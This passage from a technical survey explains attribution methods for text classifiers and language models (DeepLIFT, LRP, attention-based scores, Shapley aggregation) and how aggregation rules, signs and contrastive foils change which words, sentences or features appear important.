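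The capped classifier shows how DeepLIFT handles saturation. The classifier can be written as 1 − max(0, 1 − great − superb). Between the empty and the full text, the expression inside the maximum goes from 1 to −1, and the maximum goes from 1 to 0. The ratio of the change in the maximum to the change in the expression is −1/−2 = 0.5, so "great" and "superb" each get 0.5. Integrated Gradients gave the same answer but needed gradients at many points, whereas DeepLIFT needs one backward pass. When a function outputs the smaller of two inputs, the Rescale rule also gives all the credit to one of them, so Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, that treats positive and negative differences separately.

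Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit and divides it among the units below in proportion to what each one contributed. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 6 received 3 from one input and −1 from another. These sum to 2, so the first input gets 6 × 3/2 = 9 and the second gets 6 × (−1/2) = −3. This repeats down to the embeddings, and each layer's total stays equal to the logit apart from shares assigned to constants. The division becomes unstable when inputs nearly cancel. Inputs of 3 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, which turns a relevance of 1 into shares of 30 and −29. A common version, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the denominator to limit this.

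Some of these methods can give identical or similar weights. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with the ε-rule equals gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear units are of the form max(0, z), so LRP would also give "great" and "superb" zero weight in such a network. They also found that DeepLIFT usually came close to Integrated Gradients but diverged on a recurrent network, which processes text word by word and multiplies internal signals with each other. DeepLIFT loses completeness in such networks.

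DeepLIFT and LRP also depend on a network's internal layout. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that return the same output for every input, yet both methods gave the input features different weights in each network. Integrated Gradients gives such networks the same weights because it uses only the gradient of the function they compute. A user who asks which words affect the output would want the same weights for both networks, but someone studying the internal computation might not.

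### Why transformers are difficult

The propagation rules suit networks made of weighted sums and units with a single input. Transformers, the family that includes BERT and today's large language models, also multiply signals with each other. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and a head computes

y_j = Σ_i p_ij · x_i

where x_i is the vector of token i and p_ij is the attention weight that position j gives it. The network computes p_ij from the tokens as well, so the output multiplies two terms that both depend on the text, much like "not" times "bad". Gradient times input counts a product once for each factor, which is why the toy weights sum to 6. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that attention heads distort the total in a similar way whenever attention weights vary together with the vectors they multiply. That is likely,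 since the network derives the weights from those vectors.

Layer normalization has a different effect. This step subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides them by their standard deviation, so doubling all of them leaves the result practically unchanged. Gradient times input estimates what happens when activations shrink, and here shrinking them all together does nothing. The weights below the normalization therefore sum to almost zero, whatever they sum to above it:

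sum below = [1 − Var / (ε + Var)] × sum above

With a variance of 1 and a stabilizing constant ε of 0.00001, one part in 100,000 of the sum of the weights remains. Individual tokens can still have large weights, but the positive and negative weights cancel when added. On a transformer that classified handwritten digits, Ali and colleagues found that the sum tended to fall as the output rose.

Their remedy is to treat the attention weights and the divisor in the normalization as fixed numbers while computing the gradient. With these small code changes, the sums follow the output closely and the rankings do better in deletion tests. But holding the attention weights fixed also affects which words get credit. If we treat "not" in the toy classifier as a fixed gate on "bad", the weights become 1 for "bad", 2 for "fun" and 0 for "not". They correctly sum to 3, but "not" gets no credit even though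 removing it lowers the score by three points. In BERT, "not" also passes on its own vector and can get credit through it, so it would normally lose less credit.

Programs that use LRP can apply different rules. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers didn't redistribute relevance through the feed-forward block in each layer, which processes each token separately.

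### Attention weights as importance scores

Attention weights look like ready-made importance scores because they are never negative, they sum to 1 for each position, and the network already computes them. A common choice is to take the last layer's weights from the special marker that feeds the output layer and average them over BERT's 12 heads.

Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that information also reaches the output by routes other than attention. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights in recurrent text classifiers often correlated weakly with gradients, and that very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the alternative weights were tailored to single texts and did not come from a trained model. They added that an explanation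 isn't wrong just because another one exists.

The reply has some merit, since a prediction can stay the same under different weights even if the actual weights describe how the network reached it. But the way transformers work gives more direct reasons to doubt attention weights as explanations. An attention weight multiplies a vector, and vectors differ in length, so a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 adds less than a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2. Each layer also adds a token's previous vector to the output of attention through a residual connection, which attention weights don't reflect. The weights are also the same whichever class one wants to explain, so they can't show whether a token supports or opposes that class. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, traced attention through all the layers of four sentiment classifiers and found that deleting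 words in the resulting order reduced accuracy little more than deleting them at random.

### Combining attention with other signals

GlobEnc, by Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), adds vector lengths and residual connections without using gradients. For each layer, it multiplies every token's transformed vector by its attention weights, adds the token's own vector for the residual connection, applies both of the layer's normalization steps and measures the length of the result. This produces a table of how much each position draws on every other. Multiplying the tables of successive layers, a technique known as attention rollout, traces the final marker back to the input tokens. The method leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward blocks because their nonlinear units don't split into separate contributions. Lengths can't be negative, so GlobEnc also gives no signs. (The "Glob"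 means that it covers all layers, not many predictions.)

Modarressi and colleagues evaluated each component by its rank correlation with the magnitudes from gradient times input. On film reviews, raw attention with rollout scored −0.11, using vector lengths raised this to 0.44, and adding residual connections raised it to 0.73. Including both normalization steps gave 0.77, but including only the first gave −0.21, so a partial correction can be worse than none. These correlations measure agreement with gradient times input, which also has problems with layer normalization, so they don't establish that either ranking is faithful.

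Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, combine attention with gradients and activations. Their score for token i is

a_i = Σ_l α_i^l · Σ_d (∂f/∂A_{i,d}^l) · (A_{i,d}^l − R_{i,d}^l)

where A_i^l is the token's activation vector in layer l and α_i^l its average attention weight there. R_i^l is a reference activation from a training text that scores below 0.001 for the class. Subtracting it is meant to remove whatever the two texts share, such as features of grammar that have nothing to do with the class. The scores can be negative, but they don't add up to the logit, because the formula adds together one account of the output from each layer.

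Contrast-CAT computes a separate token ranking for each reference, with 30 references per class, and then deletes the top-ranked tokens one by one to measure how far the probability falls. It keeps only the rankings with a drop at least one standard deviation above the mean and averages them. Han and colleagues report that the method beat its competitors, but their main measure was also the fall in probability after deleting top-ranked tokens, so the selection step gives the method an advantage on that measure.

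For large language models that generate text, Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose Grad-ELLM. It explains the logit of the next token, which may be a class label such as "Negative". In each selected layer, it scores input token i as

H_i = max(0, Σ_c w_c · λ_i · v_ic)

Here v_ic is the c-th number in the vector that attention passes on from token i, and w_c is the gradient of the logit with respect to the c-th number in the attention output. The factor λ_i measures how well the token's key matches the current position's query. Huang and Chan rescale these matches to run from 0 to 1 because ordinary attention weights tend to concentrate on a few tokens. They then combine the scores across layers and, for longer answers, across generated tokens. Taking the maximum with 0 discards every negative score,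 so a token that opposes the label in some layer gets the same score in that layer as a token that has no effect.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) replaces a fixed formula with ExpNet, a small network trained to predict which words annotators would mark as important. For each token, the network takes 24 attention values, one for each direction between the token and BERT's marker in each of the 12 heads. The training therefore rewards plausibility. Such a network would probably rank "a" and "the" low for the beer-review classifier that relied on them, because annotators rarely mark articles.

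### Access to the model

The methods differ in what they need from inside the network and in what their weights can express:

| Method | Needs from the model | Negative weights? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Gradients at the embeddings | Yes | Only for some networks |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients at many points | Yes | Yes, up to numerical error |
| DeepLIFT | Activations for text and reference, a rule for each type of unit | Yes | Not if signals multiply |
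| LRP | Activations, parameters, a rule for each type of layer | Yes | Nearly, with suitable rules |
| Attention weights | Attention weights | No | No |
| GlobEnc | Attention weights, activations, parameters | No | No |
| Contrast-CAT | Gradients, activations, attention weights, training texts | Yes | No |
| Grad-ELLM | Gradients and the internal vectors of attention | No | No |

A company that offers a model only as an online service typically returns just text, labels or probabilities. Users then can't apply any method in the table, though they can still remove words and compare the outputs. Sometimes they can't submit altered inputs either. Hama and colleagues cite COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts reoffending, for which researchers had only a set of existing predictions. Hama and colleagues' method computes weights from such records by measuring how the average prediction changes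 as cases are required to match the one being explained on more features. They tested it on physics and chemistry data. Documents would be harder, since few share more than a handful of informative words.

Another option is to compute gradients on an open model that gives similar answers. The weights then describe the open model, which may reach the same label from different words.

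## From token weights to scores for words, sentences and documents

Attribution methods often return numbers for units smaller than the ones people ask about. Gradient methods produce 768 numbers per token in BERT-base, and BERT splits uncommon words into several tokens. Someone who wants to know which sentence of a complaint triggered a classifier has to combine the weights of the words in each sentence, and a summary of the classifier's general behavior combines weights from thousands of texts. Each of these steps needs an aggregation rule, which turns several weights into one score, and the choice of rule can change which items rank highest.

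### From embedding dimensions to tokens

Gradient times input gives each token one product per number in its embedding, u_1, …, u_d. Common ways to reduce these products to one score are:

- the sum, u_1 + … + u_d
- the mean, which is the sum divided by d
- the L1 norm, |u_1| + … + |u_d|
- the L2 norm, √(u_1² + … + u_d²)

Only the signed sum keeps completeness. The mean divides every token's sum by 768, so it ranks the tokens in the same order as the sum does. Both norms discard the signs, and the L2 norm gives large products more influence than the L1 norm does.

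Suppose each embedding has four numbers, and the products are 3, −3, 2 and −2 for one token and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for another. The first token's products have a sum of 0 and an L2 norm of 5.1, while the second's have a sum of 2 and an L2 norm of 1. The sum ranks the second token higher because, by this estimate, shrinking the first token's whole embedding would leave the logit unchanged. The norm ranks the first token higher because the logit is sensitive to each number in its embedding separately.

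Another weakness of the norm of the products is that it depends on the coordinates in which the network stores its embeddings. An embedding of (1, 1) with a gradient of (1, −1) gives products of 1 and −1, so the sum is 0 and the L2 norm is 1.41. If we rotate all the embeddings by 45 degrees and let the first layer undo the rotation, the network still computes the same function, but the embedding becomes (1.41, 0) and the gradient becomes (0, −1.41). Both products are then 0, so the sum is still 0 but the norm falls to 0.

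Some researchers use both rules for different purposes. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) explains a language model's uncertainty about its answers to medical exam questions. It ranks tokens by the L2 norm but uses the signed sum over all tokens to check that the contributions add up to the difference in uncertainty between the question and a set of reference prompts. The norms are not designed to add up to that difference. The check is useful because, in the paper's controlled examples, a ranking could stay stable even though the values behind it were inaccurate.

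### Consistency across translations

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how much the aggregation rule matters. They started from a criterion of Jacovi and Goldberg, that a method is unfaithful if it explains similar inputs with similar outputs differently. A sentence and its translation are similar inputs for a multilingual model, and both are natural text, so the test avoids the out-of-distribution inputs that deletion creates. It has four steps:

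1. Train two multilingual relatives of BERT, three times each, on English sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.
2. Compute word weights for English test pairs and for their Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations.
3. Match the words with an alignment program, and give each English word the summed weights of its counterparts. "8pm", for example, receives the weights of "20" and "Uhr".
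4. Calculate the rank correlation between the English weights and the matched weights, and average it over all pairs and languages.

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean unrelated ones. These are the results for explanations of the top predicted class:

| Method | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 |
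| Absolute gradient | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Embedding only, no gradient | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The aggregation rule made more difference than the attribution method. Gradient times input came last in this table with the mean and first with the L2 norm. The absolute gradient hardly changed because its values are never negative and so cannot cancel each other out.

The bottom row makes it hard to accept Zaman and Belinkov's interpretation of the correlation as a measure of faithfulness. Its scores come from the embedding layer alone and would stay the same if every later layer were replaced with random numbers, so they can't describe how the network reached its label. Yet with the L2 norm they correlate at 0.70, almost as high as the best method. Words of the same kind, such as names or punctuation marks, probably have embeddings of similar length in all five languages. Gradient times input includes the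 embedding as a factor, so part of its 0.72 may have the same source. Also, under Jacovi and Goldberg's criterion, inconsistent explanations count against a method, but consistent ones don't establish that it is faithful.

The low correlations of the signed scores also have more than one possible cause. The main one is probably that hundreds of products partly cancel in the signed sum, so small differences between a sentence pair and its translation can reorder the words. That would be a drawback for a ranking, even if the sum is the right quantity in principle. The classifier may also label the pair and its translation differently, in which case explanations of the top class concern different logits and ought to differ. This can't be the main reason, because when Zaman and Belinkov explained the loss for the correct label, which fixes the class across languages, the correlations rose only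 to 0.08 and 0.24.

The test also covered removal methods, which need no aggregation because they replace whole words. LIME reached 0.04 with 50 altered copies per text, and sampled Shapley values reached 0.23 with 25 random orders. With so few samples, much of the disagreement could be sampling noise.

The L2 norm of gradient times input did match the words marked by annotators better than the L2 norm of the embeddings alone, with average precision of 0.65 against 0.44, so the gradient adds something beyond the length of the vector. But agreement with annotators measures plausibility, and a planted cue, such as the articles in the beer reviews, tests the rule more directly.

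### From tokens to words and phrases

Suppose BERT splits "unwatchable" into three tokens. Adding their signed weights preserves completeness, so the word gets its full share of the logit. Adding their L2 norms gives the word roughly three times the score of a one-token word with similar token scores, which moves uncommon words up the ranking. Averaging the norms removes this advantage but lowers the word's score if only one of the three tokens matters. Taking the maximum counts only the token with the largest norm. Adding the three vectors of products before taking the norm lets opposite contributions cancel between tokens. Analysts who report "L2 scores for words" may have used any of these norm-based methods.

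The same rules apply to phrases. In the toy classifier, the Shapley weights are 1.5 for "not", −0.5 for "bad" and 2 for "fun", which gives these scores for the phrase "not bad" and the single word "fun":

| Rule | "not bad" | "fun" |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of magnitudes (L1) | 2 | 2 |
| L2 norm | 1.58 | 2 |
| Maximum | 1.5 | 2 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 2 |

Removing "not bad" from the full text lowers the logit by 1, from 3 to 2, which matches the signed sum. The sum of magnitudes gives the phrase the same score as "fun" because it counts the opposing weight of "bad" as support.

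Whether the signed sum matches the effect of removing the phrase depends on the weights. Leave-one-out gives "not" a weight of 3 and "bad" a weight of 1, so the phrase would score 4, four times the drop in the classifier's output when the phrase is removed.

### How length affects the score

Longer items have more weights to add up. Suppose the weights in a 100-word post are pure noise around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum of magnitudes is about 8, the L2 norm is about 1, and the signed sum is typically within 1 of zero. A five-word post with one word at 0.9 and four at zero scores 0.9 by all three rules, so it ranks far below the noisy post by the sum of magnitudes and slightly below it by the L2 norm. By the mean, the five-word post ranks well above the noisy one, with 0.18 against a score close to zero. But a one-word post with a weight of 0.3 would rank higher still, because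 it has no neutral words to lower its mean. Neutral words don't lower the maximum, but a long post has more chances to contain an extreme weight.

Summing and averaging token weights can lead to opposite conclusions, as results in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2026) show. Mohammadi had language models choose between two flights and used Shapley values to divide the log-odds of the answer among 49 pieces of the prompt. In one model, the two prices and two travel times together received 11.2% of the total magnitude, and the question, labels, instruction and line breaks received the rest. The wording therefore outweighed the flights by sum. But the four flight values averaged 2.8% each, compared with 2.0% for the other 45 pieces, so a price or travel time counted for more by mean. The sum is suited to measuring how much of the answer depended on the flights, and the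 mean to checking whether a price matters more than an ordinary word.

For a whole document, the signed sum of complete weights equals the document's logit minus the baseline logit. If a classifier scores each post separately against the same baseline, ranking the posts by this sum gives the same order as ranking them by logit. The sum is more informative when the item is part of a larger input, such as one post in a user's history when the classifier reads the whole history as a single text.

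### Shapley values for groups

Another approach is to define the groups first and compute their Shapley values directly. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) uses the ordinary formula but adds and removes whole groups instead of single features. With the groups "not bad" and "fun", the phrase "not bad" raises the logit by 1 whether it is added first or second, so its group value is 1, the same as the sum of its members' values. Grouping also reduces computation. Putting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than 10 trillion.

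A sentence's Shapley value as a single unit can differ from the sum of its words' Shapley values. For example, a classifier might give a logit of 1 to any text containing "great", "superb" or "wonderful" and 0 to any other text, and a review might have "great" and "superb" in one sentence and "wonderful" in the next. When words are added in random order, each of the three is equally likely to come first and raise the logit from 0 to 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3 and the first sentence's total is 2/3. When whole sentences are added instead, each is equally likely to come first, so the first sentence gets 1/2. The sum is higher because it counts both words in the first sentence, even though either one alone would produce the same logit.

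Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, show where such differences come from. They apply Shapley values to a model's prediction error, but the algebra is the same for a logit. A Shapley value divides every joint effect equally among the features involved:

- A joint effect inside one group goes entirely to that group under both calculations.
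- If a joint effect links one word in each of two groups, each group gets half under both calculations.
- If a joint effect links two words in one group with one word in another, the first group gets two thirds by adding up words but only half as a unit.

The three praise words have a joint effect of the last kind, worth one point. The difference between two thirds and one half explains the whole gap. The toy classifier has only a pairwise effect, so its two calculations must agree.

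Jullum and colleagues prove that the calculations agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. Independence matters because their method fills in missing features with values that are realistic given the remaining ones. In their simulations with linear models, the results differed more as the features became more correlated. Sentences in the same review are usually correlated too, so the same problem could arise when a language model fills in removed sentences. If a fixed placeholder replaces them instead, correlation between the sentences doesn't affect the calculation.

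They also report a gap for a model with nonlinear pairwise effects between independent features. The algebra above rules out such a gap, so the reported gap may come from error in their estimates, which used random sampling.

No grouping is right for every purpose. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats the limit, balance and utilization of a credit line as one block because utilization is the ratio of the other two, and changing one alone would create an impossible record. The words of a fixed expression can be grouped for a similar reason. But grouping also hides opposing effects. Mohammadi found that the share of magnitude assigned to prices and travel times rose as the other words were merged into larger units. Weights of opposite sign cancel within a unit before its magnitude is calculated, and the score for a price grouped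 with its neighbors also includes their weights. Two analysts can therefore report different shares for the same prompt and model if they divide the text differently.

### Scoring sentences directly

*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compares sentences with tokens as the unit of explanation. It describes two ways to score a sentence. The indirect way adds up the sentence's token weights, which works for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. The direct way computes Shapley values for whole sentences, dropping a sentence by replacing each of its tokens with the placeholder for unknown words. A review of 200 tokens in ten sentences has only 1,024 combinations of sentences, few enough to run the classifier on all of them and compute exact values. Token-level values for the same review would be estimates from a tiny fraction of the token combinations.

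The two ways of scoring a sentence can give different results for the reasons just described. Scoring it directly seems preferable when the user cares about the sentence as a whole, because it doesn't require dividing credit among the words first. However, a sentence with a strongly positive and a strongly negative word may score close to zero, and the user can't tell from that score which words were responsible. Token weights show this, and the user can still add them up to score the sentence.

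Zafar and colleagues found that sentence rankings were more stable than token rankings. They trained two copies of BERT from different random starting points on film reviews, then compared the top 25% of tokens and of sentences that each copy ranked for the same review. The overlap was higher for sentences. Repeated runs of SHAP on one model also varied less with sentences, as one would expect with fewer units to sample. Human annotators labelled text more accurately when shown highlighted sentences than when shown highlighted tokens.

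Their comparison of a trained model with an untrained one is less convincing, because the result depends heavily on the number of items ranked. The two models should give unrelated rankings, and with sentences the top quarters had no overlap in almost half of the reviews. But two random rankings of eight sentences would have no overlap in their top two in 54% of cases, while two random rankings of 200 tokens would almost never have no overlap in their top 50. The frequent absence of overlap is therefore weak evidence about the quality of sentence scores.

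### From single predictions to a whole dataset

Ranking the words that matter to a classifier in general requires combining explanations of many texts. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in SP-LIME, a procedure for choosing a few explanations to show a user who can't read them all. With W_ij as the weight of word j in the explanation of text i, the importance of the word is

I_j = √( Σ_i |W_ij| )

The coverage of a set of texts is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME repeatedly picks the text that adds the most coverage, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Each word counts only once, so a text whose explanation repeats words already covered adds little. The square root doesn't change the ranking of words, but it reduces the advantage of the most important ones when SP-LIME calculates coverage.

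van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, object that this score rewards frequency. A word such as "the" can accumulate a high score from many tiny weights. They propose two alternatives. One is the average magnitude over the explanations where the word has a nonzero weight. The other multiplies I_j by a factor based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the word's importance spreads over the classes:

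H_j = −Σ_c p_cj · log p_cj

factor = 1 − (H_j − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)

Here p_cj is the share of word j's importance that comes from texts assigned to class c, calculated with the same square root. H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies among all words. The factor is 1 for the words most concentrated in one class and 0 for those spread most evenly across classes.

In an invented example, "the" has a weight of magnitude 0.02 in 400 explanations, half for positive reviews and half for negative ones. "Dreadful" has one of 0.6 in ten explanations, and a surname has one of 0.7 in a single explanation, all for negative reviews.

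| Word | SP-LIME | Average | Entropy-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2.83 | 0.02 | 0 |
| dreadful | 2.45 | 0.60 | 2.45 |
| surname | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

SP-LIME's score ranks "the" first. The average ranks the surname first, even though the surname affected just one review. Only the entropy-weighted score ranks "dreadful" first.

van der Linden and colleagues tested the three scores on two small pre-BERT networks, one for the sentiment of sentences and one for assigning posts to 20 newsgroups. They removed words from each text in order of global importance and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. SP-LIME's score did only slightly better than random removal, and the first words it removed had no more effect than random ones. The average did slightly better than the entropy-weighted score on sentiment, while the entropy-weighted score did better on newsgroups.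 With 20 classes, a word can be decisive for one class and irrelevant elsewhere, which pulls down its average.

This result matters less for SP-LIME's original purpose of choosing which texts to show. "The" appears in so many explanations that the first text or two will probably cover it, and it then stops affecting which texts are chosen. But using the score to list important words is misleading.

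The average has its own trouble with rare words. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, point out that a word seen once can get the highest possible score. They use a method called Anchor, which marks a word if the prediction usually survives random changes to the rest of the text as long as that word stays. The entropy factor helped little here because most marked words occurred with only one class anyway. Their alternative treats the marks as noisy:

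score = (1/α) · (share of all marks) − (1/α − 1) · (share of all unmarked occurrences)

Both shares refer to one word within one predicted class, and α is the assumed probability that a mark is correct. A surname marked once has a tiny share of the marks, so it can't score high. "The" may be marked often by accident, but it also has a large share of the unmarked occurrences, which lowers its score. For a classifier trained to detect spam among toy reviews, "Christmas" appeared in this kind of summary as a strong sign of spam.

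LIME's limit on the length of an explanation distorts averages further. If a word occurs in 400 texts but only three explanations include it, its average covers those three and ignores the 397 texts where its weight was too small to be included. Weights from different texts also may not be comparable, since their size depends on the predicted probability and on how many words share it. *NormLime* (2019) partly addresses this by giving an explanation more influence on a word's average when the word is relatively important within that explanation.

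All of these scores except Anchor's take absolute values before combining texts. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) note in *Summarize with Caution* that many common tools do the same by averaging the magnitudes of local weights, although the local methods were not designed to give a global view. Averaging first and taking the absolute value afterwards can reverse a ranking. If "unpredictable" has a weight of +1 in half of the reviews and −1 in the other half, its average magnitude is 1 but its average weight is 0. A word that always has a weight of +0.4 scores 0.4 both ways. "Unpredictable" therefore ranks higher than that word if the goal is to find words that move predictions, and lower if the goal is to find words that consistently favor one class.

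Taking absolute values before or after averaging also affects noise. Random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 have an average magnitude of about 0.08 however many texts are averaged, whereas their signed average shrinks towards zero as texts are added. Signed averaging would therefore remove much of the spurious importance of "the". But it fails when the baseline is the average input. In a linear model, each feature's contributions then average exactly zero over the dataset, so every feature would appear irrelevant.

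Averaging separately by class avoids this problem and keeps the signs. Sudjianto and Burakov summarize the evidence in credit records by subtracting the average for applicants who repaid from the average for those who defaulted. With Shapley values, these differences add up to the total difference between the two groups, whereas with leave-one-out values they generally don't. The same calculation on a text classifier's Shapley weights would show how much each word contributes to the gap between the average logits of positive and negative reviews.

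## Supporting and opposing evidence, and what the sign means

Suppose a classifier labels a two-sentence forum post toxic, and an attribution method gives each word a weight. One sentence is mixed, with one word at +3.0, another at −2.9 and the rest near zero. The other is mild, and its only notable weight is +0.5. The mild sentence ranks first by signed sum (0.5 against 0.1), but the mixed sentence ranks first by sum of magnitudes (5.9 against 0.5). The signed sum estimates how far a sentence moves the logit towards "toxic", while the sum of magnitudes shows which sentences contain strong evidence for or against that label.

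### Four ways to order the same weights

| Rule | Mixed sentence | Mild sentence | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed order | 0.1 | 0.5 | Finding what pushed the text towards the label |
| Magnitude order | 5.9 | 0.5 | Finding everything with a strong influence |
| Two separate lists | 3.0 for, 2.9 against | 0.5 for, 0 against | Reviewing a close decision |
| Positive weights only | 3.0 | 0.5 | Highlighting the evidence for the label |

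The signed order would help a moderator who wants to know which sentence to cut. If the weights are complete and the sentences don't interact, cutting the mixed sentence lowers the logit by 0.1 and cutting the mild one lowers it by 0.5. An auditor who suspects that the classifier reacts to the name of an ethnic group needs the magnitude order, because the reaction could lower the score. A signed ranking of single words would put a name with a weight of −2.9 last.

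When words are ranked by signed weight, the strongest opposing evidence is at the bottom of the list, and the least influential words, with weights near zero, are in the middle. Someone who trims the bottom to remove unimportant words will therefore remove some of the most influential ones. Tests that delete the top-ranked words and retrain the classifier also leave in the words with large negative weights, which the classifier may still be able to use to predict the label.

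Listing supporting and opposing features separately preserves the most information. With a baseline logit of 0, a post whose supporting weights total 3.5 and whose opposing weights total −2.9 has a logit of 0.6, or a probability of 65%. A second post with one word at +0.6 and no opposing words has the same probability. In an explanation that shows only positive weights, the first post appears to have almost six times as much evidence as the second, and the reader can't tell that the classifier gave both posts the same probability.

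Researchers sometimes use several of these rules in the same evaluation. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives prompt tokens signed weights that add up to the change in the log-probability of a language model's response when tokens in the prompt are masked. It ranks tokens by signed weight for one deletion test, but uses only the positive weights for another and for locating relevant sentences among distractors. Dropping the negative weights makes sense when searching for supporting passages, but it means that the method's good results come from two different ways of using its weights.

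A ratio can show that a small score comes from large opposing contributions. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), a study of how signals combine inside image classifiers, divides the gross contribution by the magnitude of the net contribution and calls the result the cancellation. It is 5.9/0.1 = 59 for the mixed sentence and 1 for the mild sentence. The ratio depends on how finely one divides the computation. In the image classifiers, it was roughly three times as large for whole paths through the network as for single connections. For text, the toy classifier's Shapley weights for "not", "bad" and "fun" have a ratio of 4/3, which drops to 1 if "not bad" counts as one unit.

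### What the sign is relative to

The sign of a weight has meaning only relative to what the method compares the text with. In the linear film-review model, the positive words changed sign when the baseline changed from an empty review to an average one. In "not bad, fun", the weight of "bad" changed sign between leave-one-out and Shapley values.

Liang and colleagues' method explicitly compares two runs of the language model, one on the original prompt and one on a reference in which an end-of-text marker replaces all the tokens under study. It then works backwards through the network using ratios of the actual changes between the runs, much as DeepLIFT does. When two signals multiply each other, it splits their joint change equally. In the toy classifier, this rule gives "not" and "bad" 1.5 each from the bonus, so "bad" ends up at 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. A negative sign therefore means that the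 token opposes the response compared with a prompt in which all the studied tokens are missing. Deleting that token alone would not necessarily make the response more likely.

The meaning of the sign also depends on the output being explained. Achara and colleagues explain a language model's uncertainty about an answer. Their token scores are unsigned magnitudes, but the underlying contributions are signed, and a positive contribution increases the uncertainty rather than supporting the answer.

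### A higher logit with a lower probability

With three or more classes, a word can support a class by one measure and oppose it by another. Suppose a classifier sorts news articles into sports, law and weather, and we add the word "court" to an article about tennis:

| | Sports | Law | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without "court" | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit with "court" | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability without "court" | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
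| Probability with "court" | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |

The word "court" raises the sports logit by 1, so an explanation of that logit gives the word a positive weight. But it also raises the law logit by 3, so the probability of sports falls from 0.94 to 0.73, and an explanation of that probability gives the word a negative weight. The word is evidence for sports, since tennis players use courts, but it is stronger evidence for law.

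Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call such a feature a weak positive contributor. If the feature adds ξ_y to the logit of class y and ξ_k to the logit of each other class k, the condition is

1 < exp(ξ_y) < E[exp(ξ_k)]

The left side requires the feature to raise the logit of y. The right side is an average over the other classes, weighted by their probabilities without the feature, rescaled to sum to 1. Cai and colleagues prove that a feature satisfying this condition lowers the probability of y. Without the word "court", law has 73% of the probability not assigned to sports, and weather has 27%. The average is therefore 0.73 × exp(3) + 0.27 × exp(0), or about 15, which is well above exp(1) = 2.72, so the condition holds.

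The weighting matters because a word can help an unlikely class a lot without affecting the prediction much. If the classifier has only one logit and keeps the other class at 0, as in the toy model, the average is exp(0) = 1 and no feature can meet the condition. Binary classifiers with two separate logits can still have weak positive contributors.

A negative weight on a word that obviously belongs to the topic therefore does not prove that the explanation is bad. Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern in images of handwritten digits. In one image of a 7, the pixels with negative weights formed a 1, and in an image of a 9 they formed a 4. These pixels are part of the correct digit, but it shares them with the other digit.

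### Explaining the gap between two classes

Contrastive attribution avoids some of this confusion by naming the alternative. It explains the logit of the target class minus the logit of a second class, known as the foil. For leave-one-out, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, this amounts to subtracting one set of weights from the other:

a_i(target, foil) = a_i(target) − a_i(foil)

"Court" gets 1 − 3 = −2 for sports against law, and 1 − 0 = +1 for sports against weather. Both signs are right, because the word supports law more than sports and sports more than weather. In Jurafsky and Martin's three-class example, the exclamation mark gets 8.8 for positive against neutral but only 0.4 for positive against negative.

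Contrast is especially useful when two classes share most of their evidence. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) found that, for an image containing both a zebra and an elephant, plain relevance propagation gave the same map for "zebra" as for "elephant", highlighting both animals. The contrastive version highlighted only the zebra when explaining "zebra".

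Yin and Neubig (2022) adapted three methods in this way for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. In their example, GPT-2 continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the most weight to the last word before the prediction, here "from", because it determines that a verb ending in "-ing" must follow. That doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" over other such verbs. "Dog" becomes important when the foil is "crying", and "stop" does when the foil is "walking".

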